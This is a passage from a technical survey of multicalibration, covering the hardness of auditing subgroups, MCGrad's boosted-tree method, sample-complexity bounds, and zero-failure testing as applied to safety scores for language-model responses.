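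Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method is much faster than listing the groups. Any such method needs time of at least $|G|^t$ for some constant $t > 0$, where $|G|$ is the number of groups. To illustrate, a class might contain one group for each possible secret key of a cipher, with each group looking like a random set to anyone without its key. Finding errors concentrated in one of these groups would then mean breaking the cipher. The bound applies whatever kind of function the learner returns, though a developer would be unlikely to choose a class built from a cipher.

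Kearns and colleagues state that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit on every distribution for any of three much more natural classes of groups. These classes are combinations of yes/no attributes, *halfspaces* (everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold), and *polynomial threshold functions* of bounded degree, which also allow products of features in the sum.

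*Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a degree-$d$ threshold function that agrees with 51% of the examples, even when one exists that agrees with 99%. The conjecture, which used to be contested, holds that a certain kind of constraint problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of it with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The hardness result still depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, because otherwise NP-hardness would not rule out fast algorithms (strictly, for learners that use random samples, it also depends on randomness not helping). The 2010 paper also shows, without using the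 conjecture, that no efficient learner that returns degree-2 threshold functions can do better than trivially at agnostically learning halfspaces.

The first result applies only to proper learners, which must answer with a member of the class, and the second only to learners that answer with degree-2 functions. Both are obstacles for an auditor who must name a group in the class that violates the guarantee, as in the setting of Kearns and colleagues. Neither applies to the reduction for multicalibration, even now that the conjecture has been proved, because that reduction accepts any function that correlates with the errors.

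Hsu and colleagues study halfspaces when the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which usually makes learning easier. They show that even then, no polynomial-time audit of general halfspaces can guarantee anything useful, assuming that a lattice problem called learning with errors takes nearly exponential time. This is still true when the auditor only has to report whether a mistreated group exists. Their theorem concerns acceptance rates, but the same learning problem underlies both kinds of audit.

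They also prove that, for any fixed precision, an audit of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the Gaussian runs in polynomial time. Other researchers have developed tests that check whether data are close enough to the assumed distribution. If the data pass and the audit finds nothing, the classifier is certifiably fair on this class. But these boundaries always cut the population in half, so the efficient certificate covers only groups that contain 50% of the cases, not the rare groups that developers tend to miss.

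These are worst-case theorems, and heuristics often solve problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfair halfspaces over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and found that standard training methods do produce subgroup violations on real data. If a heuristic finds a mistreated group, anyone can confirm the problem on fresh data, but the hardness results mean that a search that finds nothing proves little. Hsu and colleagues raise this problem for linear regression, which comes with no guarantee, and for commercial optimisation software, which can wrongly report that no mistreated group exists because of rounding errors or faulty shortcuts.

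### Multiaccuracy does not escape the problem

Settling for multiaccuracy does not avoid the difficulty of learning, even though a perfectly multiaccurate predictor can be useless, as the case of the four kinds of response showed. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (November 2026) that anyone who can produce multiaccurate predictors for a class, whatever the labels, can also learn that class agnostically.

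Their guiding example shows why this is surprising. Toss $n$ fair coins, record each as +1 or −1, and let the label be the last coin. The class contains only functions that treat all the coins alike, such as the number of heads. A predictor that reports the first coin is perfectly multiaccurate, because every function in the class treats the first and last coins the same way. But it is useless for predicting the last coin, with a squared error of 2. A second request for a predictor may return the second coin, and a third request the third. The average of $t$ such predictors has a squared error of $1+1/t$, compared with $1-1/n$ for the best function in the class. Averaging reduces the predictors' overconfidence and preserves multiaccuracy.

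The general algorithm obtains predictors one at a time and keeps a running average of their predictions. At each step, it sorts the cases into sets by their current average and obtains a new predictor that is multiaccurate within every set. Averaging preserves what the predictors have in common and cancels their unrelated errors. The resulting predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated, a combination already known to predict as well as the best rule in the class.

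To learn a rule within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the algorithm makes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ requests, each for a multiaccurate predictor with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Using a learner to achieve multiaccuracy takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ requests. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, these come to 100,000 and 100 requests, ignoring constant factors. Although the two problems are equivalent in theory, the first direction can therefore take much more computation.

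The equivalence holds for each fixed distribution of cases, because the algorithm changes only the labels. To concentrate on a subset, it keeps the true labels there and gives all other cases labels drawn from the previous predictor. Older methods give the subset's members more weight, which can make Gaussian data non-Gaussian, and Hsu and colleagues had to design around this problem. With the new reduction, a proof that a class is hard to learn on a particular distribution also proves that multiaccuracy is hard on that distribution. Settling for multiaccuracy may therefore save a developer a great deal of computation, but it does not make an intractable class tractable.

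### Labels that no test in the class can tell from real ones

The "imitating" in the title refers to another way of reading these guarantees. A tester sees either a set of responses with their true safety labels or a copy in which each label has been replaced by the result of a biased coin toss. The coin comes up "safe" with the probability that the predictor gave for that response. The tester has to decide which version it is.

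In the dosage example, a test could count the dosage answers labelled "safe". The count would be 40 among the 1,000 real labels and about 90 among the simulated ones, which shows that the predictor is wrong about dosage answers.

Let $A(x,y)$ be the result of a test on a case and its label, and $\tilde y$ the simulated label. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, and $\tilde y$ has an average of $f(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[A(x,\tilde y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\,(y-f(x))\big].$$

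The right-hand side is the quantity that multiaccuracy keeps small, with $A(x,1)-A(x,0)$ in place of the group function. So a predictor is multiaccurate exactly when no test built from the class can distinguish its simulated labels from real ones. If the tests can also use the score $f(x)$, the corresponding condition is multicalibration. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed this view in 2021 and called it *outcome indistinguishability*.

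On this reading, the guarantee covers only the tests in the class, and a tester with a richer set may be able to tell the versions apart. In the example with four kinds of response, the multicalibrated predictor gives kind D a two-thirds chance of being safe, although D is never safe. Its simulated labels pass every test in the class, but anyone who can recognise D will quickly see that they are simulated.

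### A cheaper standard between the two

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of standards that starts at multiaccuracy and approaches multicalibration. Full multicalibration examines the errors at each score separately. Their version multiplies the errors by powers of the score instead. A predictor is degree-$k$ multicalibrated if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,f(x)^{j}\,(y-f(x))\big]\,\right| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } g\in G \text{ and } j=0,1,\dots,k-1.$$

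Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds a single condition for each group, which is that the errors must not correlate with the scores.

That one condition does a lot. Write $p(x)$ for the true probability, and suppose that the conditions hold exactly. Within any group in the class, the average of $f^2$ then equals the average of $fp$, and so

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_g[(f-p)^2] = \mathbb{E}_g[f^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_g[fp]+\mathbb{E}_g[p^2] = \mathbb{E}_g[p^2]-\mathbb{E}_g[f^2].$$

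Since $f$ and $p$ also have the same average in the group, the scores vary no more than the true probabilities do. If all members of a group are equally likely to get a safe response, the predictor must give them the same score. Multiaccuracy doesn't limit how much more the scores can vary than the true probabilities. For example, the useless predictor for the four kinds of response violates the degree-2 condition by 0.25.

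Detecting smaller faults requires a tighter tolerance. In the earlier example where half of all responses are medical, suppose medical responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are safe 80% and 60% of the time. These scores are overconfident because they exaggerate the difference in safety, but they violate the degree-2 condition by only 0.01, so the tolerance must be below 0.01 to detect the fault.

Some errors go completely undetected at degree 2. For example, if a group's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in equal shares, and the true rates are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.85, the errors are +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05. These add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the scores. The predictor therefore passes at degree 2, even though people who rely on a score of 0.5 in this group overestimate the true rate by 0.10, an error that degree 3 would detect.

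Low-degree multicalibration still needs a weak agnostic learner for the class, so the hardness results apply to it as well, but it needs fewer calls to the learner and less data. For yes/no labels, the saving is a power of $1/\alpha$. The saving is much larger with many kinds of label, such as a dozen types of harm, because the known bounds grow exponentially with the number of types for full multicalibration and only polynomially for low degrees. Degree 2 is also enough to match the squared error of the best function in the class. Degree 2 seems a sensible choice when the main worry is overconfidence within groups and no single score triggers a decision. If a developer withholds every response that scores below 0.5, accuracy near 0.5 matters most, and the example of the three scores shows that degree 2 does not guarantee it.

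### Boosted trees as the auditor

MCGrad, the software that Tax and colleagues built at Meta, carries out the search with gradient-boosted decision trees. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the trees before it.

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation, and convert the existing predictor's scores to log-odds.
2. Fit a set of boosted trees to the labels, using as inputs the named features and the previous round's prediction. Add their output to the log-odds.
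3. Multiply the total by one constant, chosen to minimise log loss. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, and this makes up for the shortfall without extra trees.
4. Convert back to probabilities and measure log loss on the validation data. If it fell, start another round.
5. When it stops falling, go back and refit the best number of rounds on all the data.

The trees also take the previous prediction as an input because calibration is a condition on scores as well as groups. A tree that can split only on features can isolate medical questions in Spanish, but one that can also split on the score can isolate those that scored between 0.85 and 0.95, which is the kind of set multicalibration covers. Fitting the trees drives the average error on such sets towards zero.

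One round is not enough, because the trees define their sets by the old scores and then change the scores. The loop repeats to approach the point where a round leaves the scores unchanged. The old and new sets would then be the same, and the predictor would be multicalibrated on every set the trees can express. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of 11 public datasets, and four of the larger datasets needed between 20 and 35 rounds.

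Boosted trees replace the weak agnostic learner here, but they lack its guarantee. A tree grows greedily, making whichever single cut helps most at the time. In the earlier example, every response scores 0.7, but the true rates are 0.5 for medical responses in Spanish and for responses that are neither, and 0.9 for the other two kinds. Cutting by subject or language alone gains nothing, because only the two cuts together reveal the errors. With an unlimited sample, the greedy rule would therefore give no grounds for making the first cut. In real data, chance imbalances will often prompt that cut, but they aren't guaranteed to.

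A safeguard against overfitting also limits which groups the trees can find. Because the score is one of its inputs, a tree can isolate the cases with the very lowest scores and, if all of them happen to have the label 0, push their scores to zero. Tax and colleagues prevent this by requiring the sum of $f(1-f)$ over the cases in each leaf to be at least some minimum (20 by default). A leaf then needs about 220 cases if their scores are around 0.9, and about 20,000 if the predictor gives each case a 0.1% chance of a rare failure. A small group with a badly underestimated failure rate could therefore stay hidden inside a larger leaf unless the developer lowers the minimum or collects a lot of data.

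Tax and colleagues benchmarked MCGrad's trees against the original patching algorithm, which had only a short list of groups to work with. They generated a large collection of groups by combining features, and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. On the groups in the short list, MCGrad reduced it by 54% without being given that list, compared with 36% for the original algorithm. At 1,000 groups, the original algorithm took about 5 milliseconds per prediction and MCGrad took about 0.02 milliseconds.

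At Meta, the researchers also ran live experiments on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard method that corrects calibration over the whole population. The version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27 and replaced the existing model in each of those cases. The earlier results for more than 120 models come from a second platform. In a later round there, log loss improved for 80.3% of 65 models, but calibration error rose by at least 26% for a tenth of them. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations, a problem that validation data can't reveal if they leave out one of those populations.

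All these production figures are averages over each model's whole population. They are good evidence that the method is practical and usually improves a model, but much weaker evidence about rare groups, whose errors hardly affect the averages.

### Groups from the shape of the population

Naming features is less work than naming groups, but someone still has to choose the features, and a language model's prompts don't come with a table of attributes. In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees for Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2025) derive the groups from the population itself, which they assume is a mixture of several hidden sources. A chatbot's users, for example, might include students, nurses and programmers, each with a typical way of writing. The groups are the clusters these sources form. A case can count towards the source it most likely came from, or towards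 every source in proportion to how likely it is to have come from that source.

Dai and colleagues study cases that arrive one at a time and belong to unknown clusters. They calibrate on all plausible clusterings at once, so the predictor can be calibrated on the true clusters without anybody learning what they are. The total calibration error grows as $T^{1/2}$ after $T$ cases, and the clusters can overlap. The more obvious method, finding the clusters first and then calibrating on each, works only if the clusters are well separated, and its total error grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the totals after a million cases are 1,000 for their method and 10,000 for the obvious one.

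The class is now defined by an assumption about where the cases come from, rather than by a type of computation. This suits failures that depend on the kind of user. It would probably miss the failures that Fedorova and colleagues found on computer-security questions, which depended on whether the model's reasoning compared several answers. Nothing suggests that such cases form their own cluster.

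### When ordinary training is enough

This effort is unnecessary if ordinary training already produces multicalibrated predictors. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* on tabular, image and text data, using models ranging from small decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were well calibrated overall after training tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too, and extra processing added little. It did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as the larger vision and language models. Sometimes ordinary calibration gave most of the benefit.

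The language models in that study are tiny by current standards, and the list of groups was short. The MCGrad benchmarks provide a partial later test, because Tax and colleagues reused the same lists of groups. On those groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% on average, while isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method, reduced it by 16%. However, all the methods started from a logistic regression, a simple model that leaves many patterns in the data unused, so there was plenty to correct. On the one dataset where the logistic regression showed little miscalibration, a medical survey of about 11,000 people, MCGrad improved on that model by only 2.8%.

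The live experiments at Meta are harder to reconcile with the idea that ordinary calibration is enough. Those 27 models were boosted trees, which are strong on tabular data, and they had already gone through Platt scaling. Correcting them by group and score still improved 24 of them. Either Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with one simple curve, had left errors that a more flexible overall correction would have removed, or the errors differed between groups. A developer can't tell which from overall measures, but can find out with little effort by first applying a flexible overall correction such as isotonic regression, then running the search on held-out data to see whether any errors remain.

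## How much data the guarantee needs

A search over millions of groups will always turn up some that look miscalibrated by chance. On a small sample it cannot tell them from the groups where the predictor is really wrong, and the remedy is more labelled cases. Learning theorists call the number needed the *sample complexity*. (Training a policy on comparisons between responses, or testing it against a list of requirements, calls for separate counts.)

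For the mass-weighted multicalibration error, the main answer arrived in April 2026. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled cases, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. Plain calibration over the whole population takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The learner has to succeed on every possible population, with probability at least two thirds. At an error of 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms, the different powers come to:

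| Power of $1/\varepsilon$ | Labelled cases at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | Plain calibration |
| 3 | 8,000 | Multicalibration, the best possible rate |
| 4 | 160,000 | Multicalibration by methods from 2022 and 2023 |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | The original algorithm of 2018 |

Progress was not steady. Two other methods from 2022 and 2023 convert to powers of 8 and 10, partly because their designers were aiming at different error measures. Exponents are comparable only within one measure. For a squared version of the error, the April paper finds a power of 3/2, but this lower exponent does not mean that less data is needed than for plain calibration. Guaranteeing an absolute error of 0.05 requires a squared error of 0.0025, and $0.0025^{-3/2}$ is again 8,000.

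### Where the third power comes from

A learner who only has to be calibrated overall can give every case the same score, the overall rate. Estimating that one average takes no more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Multicalibration often allows some pooling too. In the earlier example with four kinds of response, kinds A, C and D could share a score because no group separated D from the other two. Proving that multicalibration needs more data than overall calibration therefore requires a population and a set of groups that rule pooling out.

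The proof uses a population of $m$ equally common kinds of case, with $m$ close to $1/\varepsilon$. The kinds are ordered and grouped into consecutive pairs, and the true probabilities rise from each pair to the next. Within a pair, the second kind has either the same probability as the first or a slightly higher one. With 16 kinds, for instance, the first kinds in the pairs could have probabilities of 25%, 26.6%, 28.1% and so on, with any increase within a pair being 0.4 percentage points. Whether a pair has this increase is a hidden bit, so there are $m/2$ hidden bits in total.

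The groups must reveal the errors of any predictor that blurs these steps. Suppose a predictor gives several neighbouring kinds the same score. That score is too high for the lower kinds and too low for the higher ones, and because the steps never go down, a single cut-off separates the two. The errors may cancel over the whole population, but not among the cases below the cut-off.

Using one group for every cut-off would work, but it would require about $1/\varepsilon$ groups. The proof uses far fewer, on the order of $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$. It divides the order into blocks of one kind, two kinds, four kinds and so on, so that the cases below any cut-off form a union of at most one block of each size. Each block has a short code of plus and minus signs, and each group consists of the blocks that have a given sign at a given position, much as ten yes/no questions can tell a thousand objects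 apart. Weighted sums of these groups approximate every cut-off well enough for the argument. A predictor's average distance from the true probabilities is then at most a constant times $\log m$ times its multicalibration error.

The rest is information theory. The possible bit strings come from an error-correcting code in which any two strings differ in at least an eighth of their positions. A predictor close to the true staircase is therefore further from every other candidate, and anyone who holds it can read off the hidden string without a single mistake. Fano's inequality, a standard result, says that nobody can reliably pick one of $N$ possibilities unless the data carry about $\log N$ units of information. Here $\log N$ is proportional to $m$. One labelled case carries very little, because the two candidate probabilities for a kind differ by about $1/m$ and the information in a yes/no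 outcome shrinks with the square of that difference. The learner therefore needs about

$$\frac{m}{1/m^2} = m^3 \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^3}$$

cases. Put more simply, there are about $1/\varepsilon$ separate probabilities to learn, and each one costs $1/\varepsilon^2$.

This population is ordinary, with one feature and a probability that rises with it. But the bound is asymptotic. With the constants in the proof, even the smallest staircase the construction permits, which has 16 kinds, constrains only predictors whose error is below a few millionths. The theorem establishes how fast the number of cases needed grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A developer who accepts an error of 0.05 may need fewer than 8,000 cases if the groups allow pooling, or many more once the constants and logarithms are included.

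### Reaching the bound by predicting online

The matching method comes from *online* prediction, where cases arrive one at a time and an algorithm must score each before it sees the label. Suppose such an algorithm uses $K$ different scores over $T$ cases. Rounding to those scores costs an error of order $1/K$. Chance adds to it. Among $n$ cases with the same score, the number of positive labels typically strays from its expected value by about $\sqrt n$. If the cases spread evenly over the scores, these deviations add up to $K\sqrt{T/K}$, which is $\sqrt{KT}$, and the average error is about

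$$\frac{1}{K} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}.$$

With $K = 20$ scores and $T = 8{,}000$ cases, both terms are 0.05. In general, the two terms are equal when $K \approx T^{1/3}$, which gives an error of about $T^{-1/3}$. The number of cases needed therefore grows as the third power of one over the error.

The fourth power in the table comes from a cruder calculation, which bounds each score's deviation by what it could be if that score had received all $T$ cases. Twenty scores with a deviation of $\sqrt T$ each give an average error of $20/\sqrt T$, which takes 160,000 cases to reduce to 0.05.

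An online algorithm keeps changing its scoring rule, so it has to be converted into a single predictor for new cases. The conversion runs the algorithm once through the sample, saves the rule used at each step, and scores each new case with a saved rule picked at random. Each case in the sample was new to the rule that scored it, so the errors in that run are a good guide to errors on the population. The discrepancies between the two add up like winnings in a fair game, and their total seldom drifts far from zero. The proof has to rule out a large drift for every group and every pattern of over- and underestimates across the $K$ scores, which makes $|G|\cdot 2^K$ possibilities. The error added by the conversion depends only on the logarithm of that number and is about $\sqrt{(K+\log|G|)/T}$. For a class of moderate size, this is no larger than the online algorithm's own error.

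A predictor that picks its rule at random can give two identical cases different scores, which makes its decisions harder to explain or reproduce. Fixing the random choices in advance can make the predictor less well calibrated. Noarov and Roth (2026) give a small example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Half of all cases are identical and always have label 0, and the other half are identical and always have label 1. The predictor gives cases of the first kind a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. It is perfectly calibrated, because exactly a third of the cases that score 1/3 have label 1, as do two thirds of those that score 2/3. But if every case of the same kind must get the same one of these two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

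The difficulty comes from inputs that recur. A very common input does no harm, because the learner can estimate its rate directly, and for a very rare one the fixed coin toss hardly matters. At the target sample size, however, inputs with a mass between roughly $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon$ are too common for the second remedy and too rare for the first. Noarov and Roth give the online algorithm a confidence interval for each input, narrower the more often that input has occurred, and make it choose scores near the interval. This limits how much the random choice can matter. The fixed predictor they end up with needs about

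$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. That also improves on the April bound of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^3$, because the logarithm now multiplies only the square. For the $3^{50}$ combinations of 50 attributes from the previous section, the natural logarithm is about 55. At an error of 0.05, the April bound comes to 440,000 cases and the newer one to about 30,000, less than four times the figure for a small class.

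### When the cases keep coming

Online prediction is also useful in itself, for instance to a developer who scores live traffic and cannot assume that tomorrow's users will resemble today's. For plain calibration, this setting is harder than learning from a sample. The total error over $T$ sampled cases need only grow as $T^{1/2}$, but an adversary who chooses the sequence can force it to grow as about $T^{0.544}$, and the best known algorithm guarantees a rate only slightly below $T^{2/3}$.

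For multicalibration, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proved that a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable. Over a million cases, that is 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per case, again leaving out constants. The average error falls as $T^{-1/3}$, the same rate as with sampled data, so the adversary does not worsen the exponent here.

Three groups are enough to force this if membership can depend on the prediction. In the hard sequence, the forecaster sees the true probability of every case, so it can always forecast honestly. An honest forecaster still has chance errors at about $T^{1/3}$ different scores. Under plain calibration, it can reduce them by moving its scores away from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. The first group contains the cases whose score is clearly above the true probability, the second those whose score is clearly below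 it, and the third the rest. Moving the scores produces a steady bias in one of the first two groups, while an honest forecaster is left with the chance errors in the third.

If the number of groups is fixed and membership depends only on the case, a forecaster can avoid needing extra data by running a separate plain-calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships. With about $\log^3 T$ such groups, the forecaster needs extra data again. Audits that let decision trees split on the current score, as MCGrad does, use groups that depend on the prediction.

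### Short lists, long lists and infinite classes

Short lists of groups also need fewer cases when the data are sampled. If the list stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the learner can estimate each combination of group memberships (a cell) separately, and there are at most $2^{|G|}$ of them. Twenty groups can produce about a million cells, and at an error of 0.05 the bound is then about 420 million cases, compared with 8,000 for the general method. Leaving out constants, cell-by-cell estimation needs fewer cases than the general method only while $2^{|G|}$ is below $1/\varepsilon$, which at an error of 0.05 means four groups at most. Real groups may overlap in far fewer than $2^{|G|}$ ways, and empty cells need no data.

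The April paper left open the rate for lists of groups that grow, but more slowly than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) closes part of that gap, giving the joint rate as $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\varepsilon^3$ once the number of groups exceeds a sufficiently large power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The exact rate for lists that grow more slowly is still unknown. The uncertainty is a factor of at most about $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 at an error of 0.05, so it matters more to theorists than to someone planning a labelling budget.

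For infinite classes, such as all halfspaces, $\log|G|$ is infinite, so bounds use the *VC dimension* $d$ instead. This is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can split in every possible way. Halfspaces over 18 attributes, like those that Kearns and colleagues searched, have a VC dimension of 19. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a rate of about $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ for a learner with unlimited computing power.

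In practice, a learner has to search such a class with software, here an *ERM oracle*, which takes weighted examples and returns the best-fitting group. Okoroafor's algorithm for this setting uses about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, while earlier algorithms needed a number that grew as $1/\varepsilon^7$ or faster. For a dimension $d$ of 100 and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, that is 800,000 cases, compared with 48,000 for a learner with unlimited computing power.

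When $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to such software can do substantially better. The proof uses a class with a few revealing groups among an enormous number of random ones. Unless the learner already has the information it is looking for, some random group fits its query at least as well as any revealing group, and the software returns the random one. The learner therefore has to work out about $d/\varepsilon$ hidden facts from the labels alone, using $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases for each. The hard classes are artificial, and the theorem does not rule out shortcuts for a class with a known structure, such as small decision trees.

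Checking someone else's predictor can be computationally hard even with enough data. If the predictor uses 20 scores and the class has dimension 100, about 48,000 cases are enough to measure the predictor's multicalibration error to within 0.05. But Okoroafor proves that for some classes, even approximating this error within a small constant factor is NP-hard, although the oracle runs in linear time. For those classes, learning a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring a given predictor's multicalibration error.

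An outside auditor can get around this by measuring the error under *swap multicalibration*, a stricter standard that allows a different group at each score. Finding this error takes one simple search per score. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value certifies that both are low. However, measuring it takes more data, up to about 800,000 cases in the same example, and a high value does not prove that the ordinary error is high.

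### Weaker standards and richer predictions

If labels are scarce, a developer might settle for a weaker guarantee than multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues note that multiaccuracy takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, even when there are many kinds of label. Calibrated multiaccuracy adds calibration on the whole population. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues were the first to show that it needs fewer cases than full multicalibration. They found that the $1/\varepsilon^3$ term falls to $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$, or from 8,000 to about 1,800 cases at an error of 0.05.

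Lu and colleagues reduce the number of cases needed by changing how scores are rounded. Moving every score to the nearest of $m$ grid points introduces an error of order $1/m$. They instead move each score at random to one of its two neighbours on the grid, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged, and they place the grid points closer together where scores are common. The errors at neighbouring points then nearly cancel, which reduces the rounding error to about $1/m^2$. Four or five grid points can therefore keep the rounding error about as small as twenty would with nearest-point rounding, and fewer distinct scores require fewer cases.

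Whether the predictor is randomized matters here, although it does not for full multicalibration. A fixed predictor needs at least about $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ cases, or 2,900, multiplied by the cube root of $\log|G|$, and the construction that achieves this can take exponential time. The saving is also small for a rich class, because all these rates include the term $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$, which is 22,000 cases for the $3^{50}$ combinations. Accepting the weaker guarantee therefore reduces the total only from about 30,000 to 24,000.

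A predictor needs more data when it has to report several linked quantities. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict each patient's expected length of stay, how much the stay might vary, and how lopsided that variation is. Variance on its own may be impossible to multicalibrate. Suppose half of the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. Each half has a variance of zero, so calibration within each half requires a prediction of zero. But if every patient gets that prediction, the variance among them is 1/4, so calibration across all patients requires a prediction of 1/4. Predicting the mean as well removes the conflict because it separates the two halves.

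For $k$ linked quantities, they prove that the number of cases needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$, because the combined predictions fill a grid with about $(1/\varepsilon)^k$ cells and each cell needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. At an error of 0.05, a mean and its average absolute deviation together require 160,000 cases, and the hospital's three quantities require 3.2 million.

The same exponent applies to the averages of $k$ separate quantities. A joint guarantee over twelve types of harm therefore involves the fourteenth power of 20, which is about $1.6\times10^{18}$. A developer can avoid that by calibrating each of the twelve scores separately, on one set of cases labelled for all twelve. The guarantee then doesn't cover combinations of scores, such as responses that score high for privacy violations and low for violence.

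### Rare groups

All the rates so far concern the error weighted by group mass. Take a group that makes up 0.001 of the population, and suppose a developer wants an error of at most 0.05 inside it. Its weighted error must then be at most 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Putting that value into the general rate gives

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.00005}\right)^3 = 20{,}000^3 = 8 \text{ trillion}$$

labelled cases in the worst case.

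The task is far smaller if the developer knows which group to worry about and needs only the average rate for that group. About 400 cases from the group are enough to estimate that rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and collecting them takes about 400,000 random draws. Only those 400 need a safety label, as long as there is an easier way to identify members of the group.

Most of the gap between 400,000 and 8 trillion comes from the weighting. An overall error of 0.00005 holds the large groups to that standard too, when 0.05 would have been good enough for them. Bounds stated per group, like the original one of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, avoid this waste. For an error of $\alpha$ inside every group of mass at least $\gamma$, their algorithm needs about

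$$\frac{\log|G|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

cases. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\gamma$ at 0.001, this comes to about 450 billion before the logarithm. The bound that looks worst in the table is thus some eighteen times better than the optimal rate for this purpose. (Its seventh power appears when one sets both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to $\varepsilon$, since a group with less mass than $\varepsilon$ cannot have a weighted error above $\varepsilon$.)

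The modern online algorithm can do much better still. Its bias at each score grows with the square root of the number of cases the group itself has at that score. A group therefore needs about 8,000 cases for an error of 0.05, which takes about 8 million draws if the group has mass 0.001. The simple conversion to a predictor for new cases loses part of this gain, because the error it adds does not shrink with the group. With the same 20 scores, the converted predictor needs about 8 billion draws. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses a sharper inequality, which adapts to how much each quantity varies, for other error measures. Using that inequality here should bring the figure back to about 8 million.

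Even 8 million labels is twenty times the number needed to estimate one known average, which is roughly the increase needed to be right at twenty scores instead of one. For most safety properties, that is far more labels than people could supply, so in practice another model would have to do the labelling.

### Tests without a single failure

Sometimes a developer can reach a group directly and only wants to know whether the model ever fails there. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that chance is just under 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, and $n$ such trials bound it at about $3/n$.

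The bound applies only to the population the trials came from. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of all conversations and the model fails in every one of them. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 5% chance of including no one from the group, in which case the test would miss these failures. To bound the failure rate within the group at 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 trials from the group itself, all without a failure. That requires either sampling about 3 million conversations at random or having some way to find the group's members. Three thousand paraphrases of one prompt would not be enough, because they are not independent samples of what the group's members ask.

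The rule also often rejects models that are well within the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The test can still be used after a single failure, but the developer should plan for this in advance, since the same bound then takes about 4,700 trials. The test counts only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials bound the true rate at 0.2%. The 95% confidence level applies to one group chosen before the test, so a developer who tests many groups and reports the clean ones has to correct for multiple testing.

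## Reliability scores for language model responses

The simplest way to apply multicalibration to a language model is to add a separate predictor, without changing the model. The predictor estimates the probability that each response is correct, or safe, and the developer uses that number to decide whether to show the response, attach a warning or withhold it. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps, none of which requires access to the model's weights. A scoring method produces a rough confidence score, a calibration algorithm corrects it group by group, and a threshold turns the corrected score into a decision.

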